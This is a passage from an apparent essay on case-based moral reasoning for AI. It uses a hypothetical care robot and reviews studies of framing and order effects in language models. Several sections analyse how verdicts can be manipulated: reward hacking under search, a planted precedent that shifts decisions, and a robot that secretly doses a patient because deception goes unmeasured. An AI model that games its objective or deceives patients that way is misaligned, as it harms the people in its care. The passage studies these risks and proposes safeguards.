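Model developers also combine principles with cases in the documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026 that groups the guidance under five values. Models should serve what people really intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and take care over their work and the people it affects. The company also wants its models to use good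 judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision keeps a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions and adds guidance on using earlier conversations and other context to work out what people want.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes worked examples alongside its principles. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He made much the same complaint about an earlier version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

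A casuist would want some examples like this, because a paradigm should leave little doubt about the right verdict. But if all the examples are easy, they can leave harder cases undecided, as the care robot's settled cases A and B did with N. Pairs of examples that differ in one respect and have different verdicts would better show where the border lies. For instance, a model might explain to a landlord how to open a jammed lock, but refuse once the landlord mentions that a tenant still lives there and has changed the lock.

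The examples in the Model Spec also have a different role from precedents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when it is unclear how to apply the document, the preamble should help resolve the ambiguity, whereas a case-based method would look for the nearest example. OpenAI has a separate collection of cases for testing how well a model follows the Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes these as challenging prompts that models and human experts produced together. The company planned to add cases from real use, which would also be good candidates for worked examples because nobody invented them to illustrate a principle.

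### Finding the relevant features

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 on testing moral judgment in language models. Almost all of them gave the model a scenario in which the morally relevant features already stood out. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1%. Only one paper, which used text adventure games, made the model pick out those features from a raw stream of information.

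A third of the papers tested whether models could identify or weigh the relevant facts in a scenario, some only indirectly, by changing the scenario and checking whether the verdict changed. Identifying or weighing facts in a scenario is easier than detecting an ethical problem in the middle of another task. Only three papers tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information.

The studies of learned similarity have the same limitation. Wynn and colleagues rewrote their actions as single sentences, many of which include the reason for the action. One describes refusing to hike with a friend because he has pulled a calf muscle and is resting. Chen and Zhang used real comments but presented each one alone, with the question of whether to remove it. A good match between two such texts is weak evidence that a model would find the right precedent while working on another task.

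Feng and colleagues' list of possible answers includes asking a follow-up question, which suggests a partial remedy. A collection of settled cases could include some in which the right verdict is to find out more before acting. If a patient pushes a cup of pills away, the care robot might ask whether the patient is refusing the medicine or wants water first. Without asking, it could retrieve 15 sound precedents about refusal that don't apply because the patient only wants water.

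## Whether a similarity method does without a utility function

Russell traced the alignment problem to utility functions that fail to match human values, so a method that needs no utility function would be attractive. Peterson claimed in 2018 that programmers can implement his geometric method without specifying a utility function beforehand. This claim is only about the programmers' work, so some utility function might still give the same verdicts as the method, and the machine might still compute one as it runs.

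### What the designers have to write down

Peterson's map reduces the need for utilities but doesn't remove it. He is largely right about the programmers' work, since his students rated how similar pairs of cases were and nobody had to say how good any outcome was. But applying his cost-benefit principle requires utilities. A carmaker whose decision about a safety feature falls in that principle's cell has to put injuries and money on one scale, and somebody has to choose the scale. Decisions in the precautionary cell require something similar, because whether a precaution is reasonable depends partly on what it costs.

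### Whether a utility function could give the same verdicts

For the care robot with two settled cases, such a function is easy to find from the border between the two cells. Let respecting the refusal be worth 0 and let calling the nurse be worth

1.6 × harm − 1.4 × competence − 0.03

A robot that maximizes this function makes the same decision as the nearest-case method for every patient. The utility function in the original example was harm minus competence, so the two functions differ only in their weights and a small constant.

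Philosophers have tried to do the same for whole moral theories, a project they call consequentializing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates it with the view that people should obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it. The consequentialist version ranks any outcome in which the agent breaks no commandment above any in which the agent breaks one. It gives the same verdicts but explains them differently. James Dreier's method is to count whatever features of an action a theory treats as relevant among the action's consequences, so that a broken promise becomes a bad result. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* does this for an absolute ban on lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to their own lies.

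Dreier, Douglas Portmore and others have suggested that every moral theory, or nearly every one, has a consequentialist counterpart. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that there are limits. Brown requires a single ranking of outcomes that stays the same in all situations, with the right actions always being those whose outcomes rank highest. A theory fits this form exactly when it meets three conditions:

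- *Agent neutrality.* Which outcomes it is right to bring about does not depend on who is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas.* Every situation offers at least one right action.
- *Dominance.* If *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one situation, *y* is never right in any situation where *x* is available.

Many people think it is wrong to kill one person even to stop someone else from killing two. This constraint violates agent neutrality because it gives the killer and the bystander different aims. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues against Brown that a consequentialist can accept such constraints without making value relative to the agent. A robot's designer can avoid the dispute, since the robot needs a utility function only for its own choices, and that function may differ from the nurse's.

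Moral dilemmas matter more for Peterson's method. He thinks that where principles overlap, every available action may be wrong to some degree. A utility function cannot express this, because it always ranks something highest. But it could roughly reproduce the robot's behaviour by assigning equal utility to the actions Peterson would let the robot pick from at random.

Brown illustrates dominance with a theory that permits any action producing at least 80% of the greatest available well-being. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the option worth 80 is wrong because it falls below 96. If the option worth 120 is replaced by one worth 60, the threshold drops to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right. Since the option worth 100 is available and right in both cases, no fixed ranking can reproduce both verdicts on the option worth 80.

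Peterson mentions cyclical rankings as an obstacle, and a similarity method can produce them. Suppose a patient has missed an evening dose, and the robot can wake the patient, wait until morning or phone the patient's daughter. Between waking and waiting, the nearest settled case is about a dangerous missed dose, so the robot should wake the patient. Between waiting and phoning, the nearest case is about confidentiality, so it should wait. Between phoning and waking, the nearest case is about a patient who badly needed sleep, so it should phone. Waking then ranks above waiting, waiting above phoning, and phoning above waking. No utility function can represent this ranking, because waking would need a utility greater than itself. The geometry allows such a cycle because each pair of options is a different situation and may have a different nearest case.

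A designer could avoid these problems by scoring the options separately in each situation, giving 1 to whatever the similarity method permits and 0 to everything else. Maximizing this score reproduces the verdicts of any method that always permits at least one option. But the designer would have to run the similarity method first to get the scores, so the function would be useless as a specification. Brown also objects to making value relative to the available options, because many different rankings would then fit the same theory and there would be no single thing to maximize.

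Peterson considers it an open question whether a utility function could mimic his method, and says the answer depends on how one understands the ranking of his principles. He also considers the question irrelevant, because what matters to him is that nobody has to assign utilities explicitly. That is reasonable if the concern is how much the designers need to know. But Russell also worried about what a capable machine does in pursuit of its objective, which depends on what the machine computes.

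### What the machine computes

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed the best-known mathematical theory of choosing by similarity. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, suggest that people evaluate an act by how well it worked in similar situations. Each remembered case consists of a problem *q*, the act chosen and the result *r*. In a new problem *p*, the value of act *a* is

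U(*a*) = Σ s(*p*, *q*) × u(*r*), over remembered cases in which someone chose *a*

where s is similarity and u is utility. Suppose the care robot faces case N, the refused antibiotic, and remembers three cases:

| Similarity to N | What the robot did | Result | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Respected the refusal | The patient recovered slowly | 2 |
| 0.4 | Respected the refusal | The patient became much worse | −6 |
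| 0.5 | Called the nurse | The patient took the drug but was upset | 1 |

Respecting the refusal is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6, and calling the nurse is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the robot calls the nurse. The formula closely resembles the one for expected utility, except that similarity replaces probability. It still uses utilities. This fits the purpose Gilboa and Schmeidler give for the theory in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, which is to handle situations where the possible states of the world and their probabilities are neither given nor easy to construct.

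A designer using the theory has to decide where zero falls on the utility scale, which expected utility does not require. An act that nobody has tried gets a value of 0, so 0 serves as an aspiration level, the result that the decision maker regards as neither good nor bad. In the example, phoning the patient's daughter for the first time gets 0, which is better than respecting the refusal but worse than calling the nurse. If the designer subtracts 2 from every utility, respecting the refusal falls to −3.2 and calling the nurse to −0.5, so the robot phones the daughter. The same subtraction would not change a choice based on expected utility.

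Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, found the default of 0 implausible, since someone buying a house in a familiar neighbourhood already knows something about the house. They extended the formula to compare acts as well as problems, so the robot could estimate the value of phoning the daughter partly from how calling the nurse turned out.

Adding up past results also has a moral drawback. In *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) describe a voter who would never again support a politician convicted of embezzlement, however many good deeds the politician had done. Their axioms rule out this preference because they require that enough small successes eventually outweigh any one crime.

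Settled cases usually record a verdict rather than an outcome. They fit the formula if every approved act has a utility of 1. An act's value is then the total similarity of the cases that support it, as in Nosofsky's exemplar rule. The robot still chooses the act with the highest score, but the score measures resemblance, not how good the outcome would be. Every verdict also counts equally, so case B, where a mistake could kill the patient, has no more influence than case A, where the drug was a mild sleeping pill.

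The kernel regression in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, used people's moral ratings to predict scores for new actions, and chose by those scores. It therefore computed a utility function, and a program that searches widely for high scores may find actions that the function mistakenly scores too highly.

Some systems based on language models choose without any explicit score. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) describes simulated people who plan in ordinary language, with "no utility function under the hood". *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) models a person as deciding by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this, which is close to asking which settled case the situation resembles.

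A utility function may still describe such a system's choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports on 23 language models that chose between pairs of outcomes. The larger the model, the better a utility function fitted its choices, although nobody had written one for it. But a good fit does not show that the model acts on the function. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. Likewise, fitting a utility function to a case-based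 robot's verdicts does not show that the robot is trying to maximize it.

### What choosing an action requires

A method that only labels cases leaves out some of what a machine needs to act, including a way to handle risk. Refusing an antibiotic might carry a 1% or a 20% chance of a dangerous infection, and expected utility covers both with the same utilities by changing only the probability. A case-based designer can add the chance of harm as another scale, but then needs settled cases at several points along it. Relying on remembered results instead works less well when disasters are rare. If 1% of refusals end in a dangerous infection, there is about a 61% chance that 50 remembered refusals include none, and the machine would then treat refusing as safe.

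Sequences of actions are another difficulty. If a patient refuses a daily pill for ten days, each refusal may closely resemble the one before, which the robot was right to respect, yet ten missed doses may be dangerous. The designer can add a scale for doses already missed, but only if they foresee the problem. In *Case Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler concede that case-based decision makers look naive and short-sighted when the same choice recurs, because they may keep repeating an act that is merely good enough. A suitable rule for adjusting the aspiration level leads them to the best act in the long run. In a hospital, though, the robot may have to try worse acts on patients before it finds the best one, and the best act is still the one with the highest utility.

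A robot may also have to choose between two permissible options, such as offering the drug as a syrup and coming back in an hour. If both resemble approved cases, the labels do not rank them. This isn't always a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with a severe headache who has one aspirin left and may either take it or give it to a stranger with a mild headache. A utility function that ranked one option higher would make that option obligatory. In the drug case, the robot could ask the patient which option to use.

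### Whether a distance is easier to specify than an objective

Even if a similarity measure could replace a utility function, designers would still have to specify the measure. In the care robot example, this is about as hard as specifying the utility function, because either way the verdict on N depends on how much weight harm gets relative to competence.

A distance measure contains less moral information than a utility function. Two doctors may disagree about whether a lucid patient may refuse a life-saving drug and still agree that two such refusals are morally alike. They could use the same distance measure and reach opposite verdicts on the same cases. But they could share it only if they agreed about which features of a case are morally relevant. A doctor who thinks the patient's competence is irrelevant would measure the distances between cases differently.

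Defenders of similarity can reply that people find it easier to compare cases than to put numbers on outcomes, and Verheyen and Peterson's students did produce reliable averages. But utility-based methods can use comparisons too. IEAI (2026), a research brief from an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, notes that developers already train models on rankings and comparisons. A person says which of two answers is better, and a program can work out scores that fit many such choices. Peterson's advantage therefore holds only against utility functions that people write by hand.

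Gilboa and colleagues show how to derive both a person's similarity judgments and their utilities from the same choices between acts under different imagined histories. They compare this to the statistician Leonard Savage's derivation of probability and utility from choices. The practical question is therefore whether people compare options or cases more reliably. Judging one option better than another bears directly on what the machine should do, but judging two cases alike helps only if one of them already has a trustworthy verdict.

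A similarity method might also be better at handling values that have no common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that utility functions neglect the possibility of such values. But a distance that adds differences in harm to differences in competence also puts the two on a common scale. The result model of precedent avoids this but leaves many cases undecided, including N.

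## How verdicts shift by accident or by design

In N, the case of the refused antibiotic, the nearest-case method respects the refusal by a narrow margin (0.54 from A against 0.58 from B). If a nurse reports the harm of refusing as 0.7 instead of 0.6, the distances become 0.63 and 0.54, and the verdict reverses. The nurse might report the higher score after misjudging the infection, which is a problem of robustness, or might deliberately inflate it to get a colleague called, which is a problem of manipulability.

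### Where a case-based verdict can move

The case description is the easiest thing to change. The table shows how far one score must move, with the other fixed, before each method reverses its verdict on N.

| Specification | Verdict on N | Change in harm | Change in competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: harm above 0.5 | Escalate | Down 0.1 | No change is enough |
| Utility: harm minus competence above 0 | Respect | Up just over 0.1 | Down just over 0.1 |
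| Nearest settled case | Respect | Up about 0.03 | Down about 0.04 |
| Result model of precedent | Either | No change is enough | No change is enough |

The result model looks steady here only because it gives no verdict that could reverse. The comparison is also unfair to the nearest-case method, since N lies near its border. If patients' scores were instead spread evenly across the whole range, and each score could be off by up to 0.05, such errors could reverse the verdict for about 10% of patients under the rule, 19% under the utility function and 18% under the nearest-case method. The rule does best because it ignores competence, so errors in measuring competence can't affect its verdicts, but this also means it treats a lucid patient and a confused one alike.

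Somebody can also change a verdict by changing the collection of settled cases, without altering the description of the new one. Suppose a third case at (0.6, 0.6) is added with the verdict "escalate". It is only 0.1 from N, so the robot now calls the nurse. The third case also reduces the share of possible score pairs for which the robot respects the refusal, from about 46% to about 21%. For example, a patient at (0.4, 0.8), who is fairly competent and risks only moderate harm, now gets a nurse too. Lowering the rule's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would affect just as many patients, but everyone would recognize that as a change of policy. The added case is harder to recognize as one because it looks like just another example.

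The weights also affect the verdicts, as doubling the weight on harm showed. If the robot stores its own verdicts as settled cases, the order in which patients arrive can change what happens to them. Suppose N comes first and a patient at (0.7, 0.7) comes second. The robot respects N's refusal, stores the case, and then respects the second patient's refusal because N is so close. If the patient at (0.7, 0.7) comes first, the robot escalates, and it then escalates for N as well. With rules or utility functions, the order doesn't matter unless somebody revises them between patients.

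### Order and framing effects among philosophers

Experts' verdicts also depend on the order in which they judge cases, so a committee of experts may not be a safer source of verdicts than a robot that copies itself. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves five. One was Switch, where someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack and it kills one person there. The other was either Push, where someone shoves a hiker in front of the boxcar, or Drop, where someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

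Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. When Switch came first, 24% of people gave Push and Switch the same rating, and when Push came first, 45% did. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Order therefore also affected whether people judged two cases morally equivalent, which is a serious concern for a method that depends on judgments of resemblance.

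The study also tested framing, using a scenario in which a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving all 800. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many people would die, and 32% chose it when the same options were worded in terms of how many would be saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

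Order effects were no smaller among philosophers than among other academics. Specialists in ethics did no better than other philosophers, nor did those who said they already had a stable opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the philosopher's usual remedy, careful reflection on variants of the case. They told half the participants to consider other versions and wordings of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order effects were no smaller.

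The verdict on Push was more stable, moving by only 0.3 points (5.5 when first, 5.2 when second), compared with a full point for Switch. A designer could test a candidate case by showing it to different people at different points in the sequence and treating it as settled only if the verdict hardly moves. Push would come much closer to passing this test than Switch.

It is less clear whether principles are steadier than verdicts on cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order of the cases also changed which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. The 2015 study did not replicate this for the doctrine of double effect, which 59% of philosophers accepted after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. But the choice of cases still affected another principle: 32% of the philosophers who had seen Drop said that harming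 someone face to face is morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. So the rules a committee writes after discussing examples may depend partly on which examples it discussed and in what order.

### Wording effects in language models

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a framing effect in language models that people barely show. Their first study put 22 dilemmas to four models and 285 Americans. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, reworded the dilemmas so that the same choice was sometimes a "yes" and sometimes a "no". For example, if a roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, one wording asks whether you leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you stay on the call rather than help. Anyone who answers "no"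 to both has given contradictory advice.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, for everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the models. The models also had a stronger bias towards doing nothing. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

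Both biases would affect a care robot that consulted such a model. The bias towards inaction would favour respecting a patient's refusal, because that means doing nothing. The model might also answer "no" to both "Should I call the nurse?" and "Should I leave the patient alone?", so the verdict would depend on how the question was worded.

The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now several generations old. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer ones on 20 dilemmas, with 1.35 million trials. A yes-or-no question mixes the effects of the word "yes", its position on the page and the act of approving. Huang separated these effects by varying the wording, the order of the options and the labels independently, and scored each from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no influence.

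All 23 configurations of the models showed at least one such effect, but the kind of effect varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a combined effect of −0.91, with −0.70 from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had a combined effect of only −0.08, so a tester who just reversed the question would have passed it. But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", its answers favoured approving over rejecting, with a score of 0.42. More reasoning changed the mix of effects but did not reliably remove them, though Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting had only small ones.

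A bias towards approving could distort case-based methods in particular. In Chen and Zhang's relevance check, a model biased towards "yes" would accept too many precedents, and one biased towards "no" would reject good ones. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing neutral labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", could alter a model's moral answers.

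Changes to the story itself can also shift the verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways while keeping the conflict the same. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all 100 preserved the conflict. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided who was at fault.

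| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Asking for no verdict, only showing the story | 55.0% |

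The first figure is close to noise, because the models also changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts when given an identical post again. The effect of point of view is well above that range. The 55% partly reflects how hard it is to infer a verdict from free-form advice, since the two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most often, and verdicts that the other person was at fault changed least. This fits the casuists' expectation that verdicts are firmest in clear cases.

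Trying to influence the models can backfire. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made them slightly more likely to blame the narrator. A patient's relative who argues too hard might also get the opposite of what they want. Choosing who tells the story influences verdicts more reliably, and in a hospital somebody always has to choose whether the record gives the patient's account or the nurse's.

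A method that puts several settled cases into one prompt has to choose an order for them. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models sets of worked examples for tasks such as sorting news stories and solving maths problems. They compared ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. The average standard deviation in accuracy was about 2.0 percentage points when the order changed and about 2.3 when the examples themselves changed. Most of the models were small and none of the tasks was moral, but the result is still a reason to prefer Chen and Zhang's design, which avoids ordering the precedents by giving each its own prompt.

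### Choosing the precedent that suits

The classic accusation of deliberate manipulation dates from 1656, when Pascal argued in *The Provincial Letters*, a satire on the Jesuits, that their casuists could excuse almost anything by choosing the right authority. In *Letter V*, the narrator tells a Jesuit that he finds it hard to fast. The Jesuit suggests several excuses that don't fit, then asks whether he has trouble sleeping without supper. He does, and a handbook by the Jesuit Antonio Escobar covers exactly that case and rules that such a man need not fast. The narrator objects that he could eat a little in the morning and have his supper at night, but Escobar also rules that nobody has to change the order of his meals.

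The Jesuit is running case-based reasoning backwards. He starts with the verdict he wants, searches for a settled case that has it, and questions the narrator until the description matches. Each step looks legitimate by itself because the narrator tells the truth about his sleep and the precedent is in the book.

A doctrine called probabilism made the search much easier. It allowed a person to follow a "probable" opinion even when the opposite one was more probable and safer. An opinion counted as probable if it had considerable reasons behind it, and the authority of one learned author could be enough. Escobar had compiled his handbook from 24 Jesuit authors. Suppose each of them mistakenly permits one wrong act in ten, independently of the others. The chance that at least one permits a given wrong act is then 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. A person who needs only one author's permission can therefore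 find it for most wrong acts, even though each author is right about 90% of them.

Pascal's Jesuit lists three ways to get round an inconvenient ruling. The first is to reinterpret a word in it. The second is to find special circumstances in which it does not apply, a dishonest version of distinguishing a precedent. The third, for when neither works, is to grant that the ruling is probable but say that the contrary opinion is too.

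Jonsen and Toulmin argue in *The Abuse of Casuistry*, as the title suggests, that the fault lay in the abuse of casuistry and not in reasoning from cases. Gaffney, in a review also titled *The Abuse of Casuistry*, says they wanted to identify and vindicate a casuistry that isn't abusive, and thinks their best historical chapters are those on usury, equivocation and killing to avenge an insult. Yoshimitsu and Oshiro take a similar view. They accept that some Jesuits picked convenient authorities to justify their own conduct, but deny that this has to be an essential defect of casuistry.

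This answer seems right about probabilism. Reasoning by resemblance does not imply that one favourable precedent is enough. A casuist who had to follow the closest paradigm, or the weight of several, could not have used the 24 authors that way. The Church condemned the most lax conclusions three times between 1665 and 1679. Alphonsus Liguori later defended a stricter rule, under which a person may prefer an opinion to the law only if the reasons on both sides are equally strong.

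But the answer is less convincing about the choice of description. A person can ask leading questions until the facts fit a precedent without relying on probabilism. It is fairer to say that casuistry has no built-in defence against this and relied on the casuists' honesty, whereas a machine's designers would have to build a defence.

### Loopholes and thresholds in rules

Some of Pascal's best examples are about rules. Pope Gregory XIV had ruled that assassins could not claim sanctuary in churches. The casuists defined an assassin as someone who kills for money, so a man who murdered treacherously as a favour to a friend kept his right to sanctuary. Under the Gospel, people must give alms from their surplus. One author argued that whatever people save to improve their own or their relatives' position is not surplus, so even kings hardly ever have any.

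A case-based method would handle the killer better. A man who murders as a favour resembles one who murders for pay in nearly every respect that matters, and payment is a weak reason to treat them differently. A rule is easier to escape because it depends on a few words, and redefining one of them can exempt a whole class of people. Someone trying to escape a comparison with settled cases has to explain away the whole resemblance.

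Sharp thresholds are another weakness. In *Letter V*, Escobar considers a man who will turn 21, the age at which fasting becomes a duty, at one in the morning on a fast day. Since the man may eat as much as he likes before one, Escobar concludes that he need not fast for the rest of the day. The care robot's rule is just as brittle, because the robot respects the refusal at a harm score of 0.50 but calls the nurse at 0.51. A nurse who knows the threshold can choose a score to get the verdict they want.

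The nearest-case method has an equally sharp border. For a patient with N's competence, it falls at a harm score of about 0.63. Nobody wrote that number down, so it is harder for a careless manipulator to aim at, but anyone with the settled cases and the distance formula can work it out. An honest nurse is also less likely to notice when a patient is close to the border, which makes accidental shifts in the verdict harder to catch.

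### Gaming an objective and gaming a resemblance

A utility function can go wrong without anyone trying to cheat, because the machine itself searches for high scores. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the winning plan's score is error. A machine that picks the best of 10 plans overestimates the winner by about 1.1 standard deviations, and one that picks the best of 1,000 overestimates it by about 2.3. In this example, the winner still improves with more search. But if a few plans have enormous errors, those plans will win, and a more capable machine will find more of them.

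Cheung and colleagues measured a milder effect of training towards an imperfect objective by comparing three versions of the model Llama 3.1, as Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The version tuned to be a good chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". The bias towards "no" made its advice depend on how a question was worded. The version without any such tuning did not have these strong biases, and neither did one tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier concludes that efforts to produce what the company and its users considered good behaviour induced the biases, and that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect them. The comparison covers only one family of models, and it shows an unwanted side effect of training rather than a model exploiting loopholes in its objective.

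Distortion becomes a danger when a robot generates many plans and chooses the one that looks most like an approved case. A robot that receives a fixed description and looks up the nearest verdict has nothing to maximize, so it has no reason to distort anything.

Suppose that in the approved case, a nurse explained a drug and the patient calmly took it. The robot compares plans with this case on two scales, whether the patient takes the drug and how calm the patient is, and the approved case scores (1, 1). Explaining the drug to a new patient would probably score (0.7, 0.8), which is 0.36 away from the approved case. Crushing the pill into the patient's food scores (1, 1), a perfect match. The robot therefore chooses to deceive the patient, because neither scale measures deception. Russell's warning about variables missing from an objective applies equally to a similarity measure.

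There is one important difference, however. If the designers add a scale for whether the patient knows about the drug, the secret dose is at least 1 away from the approved case, and explaining wins again. They don't have to decide how much knowledge is worth compared with calm or with another dose. They only have to list it, and the robot will try to keep it where it was in the approved case. More precisely, a plan at distance *d* from an approved case cannot differ from it on scale *i* by more than

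*d* ÷ √*w*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of that scale. A utility function that adds up the same scales gives no such guarantee. If it has no upper limit on the value of doses, for example, enough extra doses can outweigh any loss of trust.

Resemblance also has a maximum, because a plan cannot be more like an approved case than the case itself. The robot therefore gains nothing by pushing a score to extremes, but it will reject a plan that is better than anything in its collection. That trade-off may be a good one for a care robot, although it would be a poor one for a machine meant to discover new treatments.

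The protection weakens if the measure adds up resemblance across cases, as Nosofsky's rule does, because a plan can then score well by resembling many stored cases instead of closely matching the right one. With learned measures, nothing guarantees that the embedding records deception, and a robot that writes its own descriptions could score well by choosing familiar words. The robot could also change the patient's situation to fit a precedent. In a human example from *Letter V*, the Jesuit Filiutius excuses a man from fasting even if he has exhausted himself on purpose to get the excuse. A robot that scores better when patients look competent might ask for their decisions only in the morning, when they are most alert. A good nurse might do that too, for the patient's sake, but the robot would have no reason to come back in the evening when an urgent decision was due.

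### Safeguards

One precaution is to use several measures and act only when they agree. If two weightings give different verdicts on N, for example, the robot should ask a person. This helps against a flaw in one measure, but measures that use the same description will make the same mistake if the description is wrong. Straight-line and city-block distance both put N closer to A. If the nurse raises the harm score, the straight-line verdict reverses at about 0.63 and the city-block verdict at 0.65, so a report of 0.7 reverses both.

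In Huang's study, models stated their decisions in free text, and other models then recorded those decisions. The decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with ratings on numerical scales, so agreement between different answer formats can recover a judgment that a yes-or-no question distorts. But all the formats began with the same account of the dilemma, and none could correct a false one. To guard against a false account, two people should describe the patient separately, before either knows which settled cases the robot will use.

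Freezing the collection of cases blocks sudden additions like the one at (0.6, 0.6), but it also preserves any mistakes and does not stop people from citing existing cases selectively. It is better to freeze the collection between scheduled reviews and calculate the effect of each proposed case before accepting it. If a committee saw that one new case would reverse the verdict for a quarter of all possible patients, it would probably want to discuss that case. Some proposed cases should be rejected before their effect is calculated. Feng and colleagues warn that a case makes a weak precedent if people have no firm view about it or if key details are missing.

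Published reasons make favouritism harder. Under the reason model of precedent, anyone who escalates because of a patient's new sedative has to accept the same reason for later patients, including those they would rather leave alone. But a committee can publish a respectable reason that wasn't its real one, and a language model's explanation is weak evidence that its verdict is stable. van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models designed to reason at length, and these still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. When a model checked its conclusion under all three ways of asking, its verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it checked under none of them. This is probably because models check themselves more on hard cases, so a long and careful explanation may be a sign that the verdict is unstable.

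Requiring people to cite contrary cases is the most direct reply to Pascal. If each of the 24 authors wrongly permits one act in ten, the Jesuit who found one author in favour would usually have to cite more than 20 against. HYPO already worked this way, answering one side's precedent with counterexamples for the other side. The care robot could report the nearest case for each verdict and its distance, and a nurse who saw distances of 0.54 and 0.58 would know how close the decision was. The same report would not expose a corrupted collection. With the planted case at (0.6, 0.6), the distances would be 0.54 for respecting the refusal and 0.1 for escalating, so the decision would look easy.

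The robot could also refer a case to a person whenever a small error in the scores would change the verdict. If errors can be as large as 0.05, it would refer about 18% of all possible patients. But in a hospital, referring a case usually means calling the nurse, which is one of the two verdicts in dispute. Anyone who wanted to overrule a patient's refusal would only have to make the case look doubtful.

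## Situations that no settled case resembles

Checking whether a small error would change the verdict protects patients near the border, but not patients who are unlike every settled case. Suppose a fully competent patient refuses a life-saving drug, a case with harm and competence scores of (1.0, 1.0). The nearest settled case is B (0.9, 0.2), the badly confused patient who refused a heart drug, at a distance of 0.81. Case A (0.1, 0.9), the clear-headed patient who refused a sleeping pill, is 0.91 away. The robot therefore calls the nurse to overrule the refusal. Yet under medical ethics and the law of many countries, competent adults may refuse treatment even if they will die without it.

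An error of 0.05 in the scores could not reverse this verdict, so the robot would not refer the case to anyone. The case even looks safer than N, because the two distances differ by 0.10 here and by only 0.04 for N. The check tests whether one settled case is clearly closer than the other, not whether either is close.

### Answers at any distance

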